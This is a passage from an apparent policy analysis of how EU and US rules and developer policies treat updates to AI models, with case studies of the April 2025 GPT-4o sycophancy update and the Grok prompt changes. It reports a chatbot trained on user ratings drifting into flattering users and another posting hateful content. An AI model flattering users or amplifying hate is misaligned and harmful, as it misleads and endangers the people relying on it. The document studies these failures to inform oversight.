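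The Act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this with an approach that refers back to the Blue Guide. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the amount of computation used to train the modification (its training compute), measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute.

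For many large language models, engineers can estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

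One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A software company that fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of legal documents would use about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the threshold. It would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

If the company can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, it is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose.

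The fixed thresholds can be much stricter. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that didn't know its training compute would become a provider after modifying it with about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 79 billion tokens. A company that knew the figure could use 63 times as much before becoming a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask developers how much compute the original training used.

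A modifier that crosses the threshold generally has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it chose mainly because it expects that number to grow.

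The Commission treats the original developer differently. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities, and to include any later development by the same provider or on its behalf, before or after release. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore train it on another 5 trillion tokens without legally creating a new model, while an outside company that trained it on slightly more would become the provider of a modified model. The Commission takes this approach because developers constantly merge, compress and retrain models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

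Throughout the model's lifecycle, the developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk continuously, and more thoroughly before important decisions. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds details on updated models. But under the Commission's approach, a major update does not by itself trigger the duties that come with a new model.

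Whether an update counts as a new model also affects the deadline for compliance. Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this date to a model's entire lifecycle. A developer that released a model in July 2025 and substantially retrained it a year later would still have until August 2027, but a model from a new pre-training run in 2026 would have to comply as soon as it went on the market.

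### Compute as a measure of changed risk

The main advantage of compute is that companies can estimate it before training. It also reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Because the threshold is relative, it applies equally to small and large models. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same documents takes about ten times as much compute, so a single fixed limit would have made it easier to become a provider by modifying a large model than a small one.

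The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is probably a worse proxy for risk. For example, someone could fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model on one million tokens of examples in which it answers dangerous requests that it used to refuse. This would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one five-millionth of the threshold. If the training succeeds, the model may be far more dangerous even though its underlying abilities have hardly changed. Adding a tool or removing a separate safety filter can also increase risk, and neither requires any training compute.

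The threshold can also be too strict. A company might use more than a third of the original compute to teach a model several smaller European languages, which could change its capabilities considerably without making it more dangerous.

When a company modifies a model through distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model, the Commission lets the company leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. The modifier could therefore gain abilities that took an enormous amount of compute to create and count only a small part of it. Compute estimates may also be wrong by up to 30%, so a modification estimated at 30% of the original compute might really be anywhere from 21% to 39%, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold.

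These weaknesses would matter less if the Commission treated the threshold as only an indication, as its guidelines describe it. The guidelines require a case-by-case assessment, so a small modification with serious consequences could in principle make whoever made it a provider. But in its answers to common questions, the Commission tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of training would have good reason to think it had not become a provider.

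Article 25 still applies when a modified model becomes part of a high-risk system. A software company that fine-tuned a model on legal documents would have to meet the high-risk requirements if it sold the result to courts for a use listed in Annex III, however little compute it used. Outside those uses, the compute rule does not cover modifications that increase risk but use little compute.

### Delayed dates and missing guidelines

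The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The reasons included delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

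Under Article 111(2), the rules generally cover a system that was on the market before these dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a recruitment tool released in 2026 may therefore still sell it in 2028 without a conformity assessment if its design has not changed significantly. This gives the provider an incentive to classify changes as insignificant, or to avoid improving the tool at all.

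The Commission must issue guidelines on how companies should apply the definition of substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described these guidelines as forthcoming, and the Commission has apparently not published them since. On 19 May, it released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, more than three months after the original deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

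CERRE wants the guidelines on substantial modification to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, and to explain how the rule applies to testing. Developers often give some users an updated version and compare its results with those of the current one. For a high-risk system, this could count as research on a future version or as deployment of a modified system that needed a new assessment first. The Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models, so their developers have less guidance on when a public test becomes a release.

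## Current rules for updated frontier models

Under the European Commission's lifecycle approach, a developer can retrain its own model heavily without legally creating a new one. The developer must still reassess the model's risks at some point, and a voluntary EU code, state laws in California and New York, and developers' own policies address when. None of these requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing an update, so much depends on how the company decides whether an update is significant.

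### The EU Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Expert working groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake drafted its safety and security chapter. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyber-attacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

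A signatory sends a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. In it, the company explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

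- a condition that the company itself listed in the report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or resources have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people use the model, or build it into other products, in a materially different way;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
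- new evidence, including better testing methods, suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Only the second of these normally involves a change to the model. A company may therefore have to reassess an unchanged model because researchers have found a better way to test it. Similarly, after the valsartan contamination, companies had to re-examine medicines whose manufacture had not changed, but in that case regulators had to order the re-examination.

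The Code also covers some changes that the one-third compute rule does not, such as adding a tool or loosening a safeguard that the company relied on to justify the release. But it would probably not have covered the three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, because they did not make a catastrophe more likely.

If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It does not have to repeat earlier work that still applies. For example, if the company lets an existing model control a web browser, the weights are the same, so the old results on how much the model knows about viruses may still be valid. The company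 would need new tests of whether the model can carry out a cyber-attack through the browser, and perhaps of whether it can order dangerous materials.

For other grounds, such as an incident, the company has a "reasonable" time to update the report.

The Code of Practice suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days to do a full assessment for most risks and methods. A developer that updates its model every two weeks could hardly allow that much time for each update, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that most of its updates are not material.

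Two other duties limit how long a company can keep reaching that conclusion. Throughout the model's life, the company must run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It might define these points by time, training compute or the number of people with access to the model. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

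The company can skip the six-month update in three cases: if the model's capabilities, tendencies and resources have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The six-month limit partly addresses the accumulation of small updates. Even if each update leaves the old justification intact, the company has to examine their combined effect when the next report is due, unless an exception applies.

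The company makes all these decisions itself. The Code suggests that at least one senior manager who supports and monitors the company's risk management should have no responsibility for research or products. The company must have independent evaluators test the model during a full assessment, unless the model is similarly safe or safer or the company has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators measure the model's risks but do not review any earlier decision that an update was too small to need a full assessment.

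The AI Office gets access to an updated report within five business days of the company's final internal approval, and sometimes later if the company first sends an interim version. The updated model may already be in use by then. The report must include a version number and a list of changes with reasons. Officials receive this record without having to ask for it, whereas the FDA must ask to see a letter to file.

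### Models that are similarly safe or safer

Some new versions, such as smaller or cheaper ones, are no more dangerous than a model the company has already assessed. The Code of Practice lets a company apply lighter requirements to such a version if it can show that the version is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model".

The new version has to meet three conditions for each risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new version could cause harm. The new version's scores on all relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no other difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that could materially increase the risk. The Code allows minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover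 measurement errors and gaps in what the company knows about the reference model.

Suppose the reference model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a test of laboratory work with viruses and 40% on a test of hacking, while a cheaper version scores 57% and 52%. The company could treat the cheaper version as similarly safe with regard to biological weapons if it also met the other two conditions. But a 12-point gain on the hacking test would be hard to describe as minor, so the company would have to assess the hacking risk in full.

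This resembles the non-inferiority test for Fibresolve, except that IMVARIA had to show that its software had not become much worse at finding disease, whereas a model developer has to show that its model has not become better at causing harm. Both results are only as reliable as the benchmark. A model that scores lower on virology questions could still be better at coaching a novice through an experiment if the test did not measure coaching.

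A company does not need outside evaluators for a risk on which the new version is similarly safe or safer. If this holds for all the risks, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates and from publishing a summary of the Model Report.

A model can serve as a reference only if a full assessment found its risks acceptable or it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A version that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similarly safe does not seem to qualify. If so, the company can't compare each lightly assessed version with the one before it, and the baseline shifts less easily than it does for 510(k) devices. The rule is weaker for models from before July 2025, since a company can use one as a baseline even if it never went through the Code's assessment.

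A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it gives novices more help with weapons than its developer thought. A company that relied on the comparison for another model then has six months to find a new reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on "large" developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

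California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. All developers must describe the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the system card that many companies already publish with a new model.

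Section 22757.12 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The section does not define how much modification is substantial, so the developer both writes and applies the test, whereas a device maker applies a test set by FDA regulation.

The company's test still has some legal force, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company wrote that any update with more than a 5-point gain on a hacking benchmark was substantial, it would break the law by releasing an update with a 10-point gain without a report. A vague test, such as "major changes in capability", would be much harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove that the company had misread its own words.

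The company can also change the test without anyone's agreement, unlike a device maker that wants to alter its change control plan. It has to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework. They must still produce a report for a substantially modified model, but Section 22757.12 does not require them to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

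The law also does not directly require anyone to repeat a test. A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework. If the framework allows it to carry over an old result after a particular kind of update, the developer can report that result.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words. Governor Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

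The definitions in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, do not include "substantially modified". Large developers must again set out the test in their own frameworks, this time "in detail". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a large developer's failure to follow its framework counts as a violation. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, so New York may eventually set a common test.

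An update can also bring a model under the New York law. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes computation used for fine-tuning and other later training. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model would become a frontier model.

In New York, a developer must publish a report only when it makes the model available for others to use. A company that updates a model for its own researchers does not have to publish a report on that version, even if the model has become much more capable. Both states separately require large developers to send them regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

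### Anthropic's policy

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The company's legal test for a substantial modification therefore belongs in the compliance framework. The voluntary policy has its own triggers, which depend on elapsed time and gains in capability.

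Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Under the policy as revised in 2026, it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same for a model used only internally if that model poses a significantly greater risk from misaligned behaviour or from automating AI research. The company then has 30 days to publish.

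The policy gives no number for "significantly", but it sets a helpful baseline because Anthropic compares a new model with the models it has analysed, even if it has released others since. If Anthropic released five models, each slightly more capable than the last, it could not avoid an analysis by comparing the fifth with the fourth unless it had already analysed the fourth.

Anthropic's policy addresses changes in safeguards less promptly than increases in capability. If Anthropic loosened a filter on a released model, the policy would not require a separate analysis, because the model would be no more capable. The company would have to discuss a noteworthy change in its next Risk Report, which could be several months later. It also promises to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a company would have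 to finish a full assessment before deliberately loosening an important safeguard.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approve each Risk Report and decide whether the company may go ahead with its plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if a major part of the company's argument is that other developers' models would pose much the same risks anyway.

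An outside review is required if a Risk Report covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a release. They review the report as a whole, so nobody outside the company has to confirm a decision that a particular update was not significantly more capable.

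### How the numerical triggers disappeared

Developers' first policies relied more on numbers, many of them based on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The company also wanted its tests to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would probably stay below the danger level even with six times as much effective compute.

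Anthropic (2026) includes the company's account of how this worked in the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because it thought a rushed team would be worse at finding out what the model could do. The sixfold buffer was harder to apply. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and it admitted that it could not confidently predict a larger model's behavior with its methods. It judged that neither failure had created more than minimal risk.

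The early policy also set firmer consequences for a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company replaced this system in February 2026, when it introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also suggests that developers across the industry could write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

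By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also dropped the compute multiples that triggered new evaluations. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

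The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. In the September 2025 version of its own framework, Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Neither company required an outsider to confirm that an update fell below its threshold.

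Anyone who knows the figures can easily check a fixed multiple, but it is a poor guide to updates that use very little compute. The newer wording can cover a new tool or an unexpected skill, but it leaves the company to decide what "significantly" means. Device makers and the FDA have disputed that word since the 1990s.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic's voluntary policy |
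|---|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | The latest Model Report, or a safe reference model | The existing model; the laws do not specify a version | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Who classifies the change? | The developer | The developer | Anthropic |
| By what test? | Whether the case for accepting the risk is "materially undermined"; for the most capable models, also whether six months have passed | Whether the model is "substantially modified"; large developers write their own test | Whether the model is "significantly more capable"; Risk Reports also follow every three to six months |
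| What evidence and approval follow? | A full assessment before release of a deliberate change; no official approval | A public report by the time of release; no official approval | A published analysis; two executives approve the regular Risk Reports |
| Who checks afterwards? | The AI Office | State authorities; in New York, the attorney general can seek penalties | The board and the trust; outside reviewers in some cases |

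### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4.6, a point release that followed Opus 4.5, shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold based on judgement. Under the company's policy at the time, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own.

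Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 rather than carrying over its earlier finding that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold, and concluded in February 2026 that the new model had not crossed it either. But the company acknowledged, as it had in the system cards for both models, that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

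Anthropic had prepared for this when it launched Opus 4.5 by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The company thus did much of the work it would have had to do if it had found that the model crossed the threshold, without first having to determine whether it did, which was hard to establish with its tests. Anthropic still had to judge whether a model clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, but that is easier than judging whether it could replace a researcher. Opus 4.5 also gave the company a fixed point of comparison for later releases.

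Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the old threshold system. A point release like Opus 4.6 would now need its own risk analysis under the policy only if Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed. Otherwise, the company could wait for the next Risk Report.

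## The GPT-4o and Grok updates of 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a new version under the same name. The update had been through the company's usual checks. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI rewrote the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without the company's review. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler. Both companies published explanations, so we can ask how the rules for devices, aircraft and medicines would have treated these updates.

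### A new reward for GPT-4o

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. For each update, engineers typically tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them and evaluated the result.

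Much of the training was reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a request, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT.

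Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.78 to 0.66, if user ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.60 if they count for half. Training would then push the model towards flattery without anyone having asked for it.

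The GPT-4o update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem only to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

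### Why the checks missed it

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test (some users get the new version) | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and returned more often |
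| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The gap is surprising because the hazard was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the rival developer Anthropic built a sycophancy test in 2022, and that OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid.

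Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. On either account, experienced staff had warned the company, and it released the update because users in the A/B test liked it.

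The A/B test was a poor way to judge the update, since people tend to like flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. A larger A/B test would therefore probably have favoured the update more clearly. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to test it, so the test could not show that the ratings were a bad guide.

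OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems, including hallucination (making things up) and deception, block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try a version earlier. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

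### Two changes to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning and restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. It was the second such incident that year. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for a prompt change that kept Musk and President Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation.

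xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders compare one prompt with the next, but it does not expose every kind of change. The Decoder noted that in April Grok had stopped repeating its criticism of Musk and Trump even though, according to xAI, the prompt was the same.

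*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the weekend of 4 July not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained the posts differently in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that late on 7 July, an update to code that ran before Grok's replies had accidentally restored old instructions. These described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and had it match the tone of the post it was answering. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to reinforce it. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

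The deliberate instruction and the accidental ones came within days of each other and pushed Grok in a similar direction, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Decoder reported that xAI also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, the model in use at the time. The removal suggests that the company did not think the code update was the only risk. On 12 July, Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that the foundation model contained too much "garbage", according to Maginative (2025).

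Prompt edits can still have large effects. According to The Decoder, The New York Times asked Grok a set of questions under successive versions of its prompt and found that by 11 July the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them.

### Updates that went wrong in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually complete history of the three changes that made its programming tool worse in the spring of 2026. One was an instruction to write less, which the company had tested for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Running the broader tests before release might have stopped the change.

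The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers have. It also plans to hold any change that might make the model less capable for a waiting period, then release it gradually.

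OpenAI had a less harmful problem that lasted longer. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Engineers had reused some of the model's answers as training data, which probably helped the habit spread. A reviewer who assessed the reward only for its effect on the Nerdy personality would have missed the increase in other answers.

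On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after adjustment for length, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions.

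In this case OpenAI's tests found the loss of accuracy, and the company published the result and released the update anyway. The new version was less accurate than one baseline but still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. A non-inferiority margin set in advance would have shown how much accuracy OpenAI was willing to give up for less flattery.

Such comparisons depend on records of each version, which OpenAI now publishes more promptly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared 24 days after the update it described. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on the day of release, distinguishes the July and August versions of the same models by month. The safety card for the next release, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on mental health, hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users.

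### Minor or major?

Under the FDA's test for devices, the GPT-4o update would probably have been major. A new reward signal could affect every answer, including those to people who asked about their health or whether to act on an impulse. The update would also be hard to describe as having no "appreciable effect", the aviation test for a minor change. But OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it would probably have classified it as minor. The triggers in developers' safety policies mostly concern catastrophic risks and would probably not have applied.

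The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This shift made flattery more dangerous, but a regulator that compared only the old and new models would have missed it.

A predetermined change control plan might also have allowed the update. OpenAI could have listed "retrain on user ratings to improve helpfulness" as a planned change and required good results on its existing tests and in an A/B test. The April version would have met those criteria. It would also have satisfied the FDA's request to test planned changes together, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. A plan would have helped only if someone had asked beforehand what a model might learn from thumbs-up ratings and had added a limit on flattery.

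A major classification would have helped for the same reason, if it had brought in a reviewer who asked that question. Running the existing tests on more conversations would have achieved little, just as repeating the release tests would have for valsartan. A reviewer was more likely to ask a useful question about GPT-4o, because researchers already knew about sycophancy and OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong.

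Whoever made the May change to Grok bypassed review, so rules for classifying changes would not have stopped it. A plan would not have covered it either, and a device maker that released such a change would breach its quality system. The practical remedy is a technical control that prevents any employee from deploying a new prompt alone.

The deliberate July instruction to Grok loosened a restriction, so a rule like the American one on weakened drug warnings would have classed it as a major change. Hate speech is also a familiar hazard, and xAI could have tested for it before release by putting Grok into hostile threads.

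The code update is harder to classify, since an engineer could reasonably consider it minor maintenance. Change impact analysis, as practised in aircraft software development, would have been more useful than classification. An engineer who traced which instructions reached Grok after the update could have found the old ones. xAI's controls from May applied to prompt edits and might not have covered a code change that altered the instructions indirectly.

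### What rollback made possible

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. Makers of physical products can rarely act so quickly, since surgeons, for example, can't remove hundreds of thousands of faulty defibrillator leads in a day.

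A fast rollback helps only once the company has recognised the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to many users, but Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the lower default effort in Claude Code and 15 days to fix the reasoning bug. Rollback also cannot undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

Rolling back an update may restore a version with the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because reverting further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Unless OpenAI made changes the reporters did not describe, that version remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not show how much any one update contributed, but they make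 it risky to treat the earlier version as safe merely because users complained less about it.

Some people also suffer when a company replaces a model they are used to. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend, although experts considered it safer. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions responded to a personality update with grief.

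A company can't always remove a fault by restoring an earlier version, because the fault may already have entered the next model's training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before engineers found the cause of the goblin habit. The new model had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress it.

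## Who classifies a change and who checks

OpenAI decided on its own that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too subtle to announce. Makers of devices, aircraft and medicines also often make the first decision about a change, but in many cases they must tell a regulator or get its agreement. The table shows four ways of dividing this power. It includes the regimes for US nuclear plants and car software, which have detailed rules on this.

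| Arrangement | Examples | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides and keeps a record | Letters to file for 510(k) devices | The record, if an inspector asks for it |
| The company decides and notifies the regulator | Annual reports on medicines; changes to US nuclear plants | A notice or summary, often after the change |
| Delegated staff or an approved organisation decides under audit | Boeing's ODA unit; European aircraft design organisations; carmakers' software updates | The organisation's procedures and some of its decisions |
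| A regulator or outside body decides | The FAA's decision on whether a change to an aircraft is "significant" | The company's proposal and data, before the change |

AI developers mostly work under the first arrangement. The EU Code of Practice moves its signatories towards the second by requiring them to send the AI Office updated reports listing their changes.

### Changes to nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear plant on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. Under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), the operator may change the plant without the NRC's approval unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets one of eight criteria. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the rule as it stood in July 2026. The operator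 must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would:

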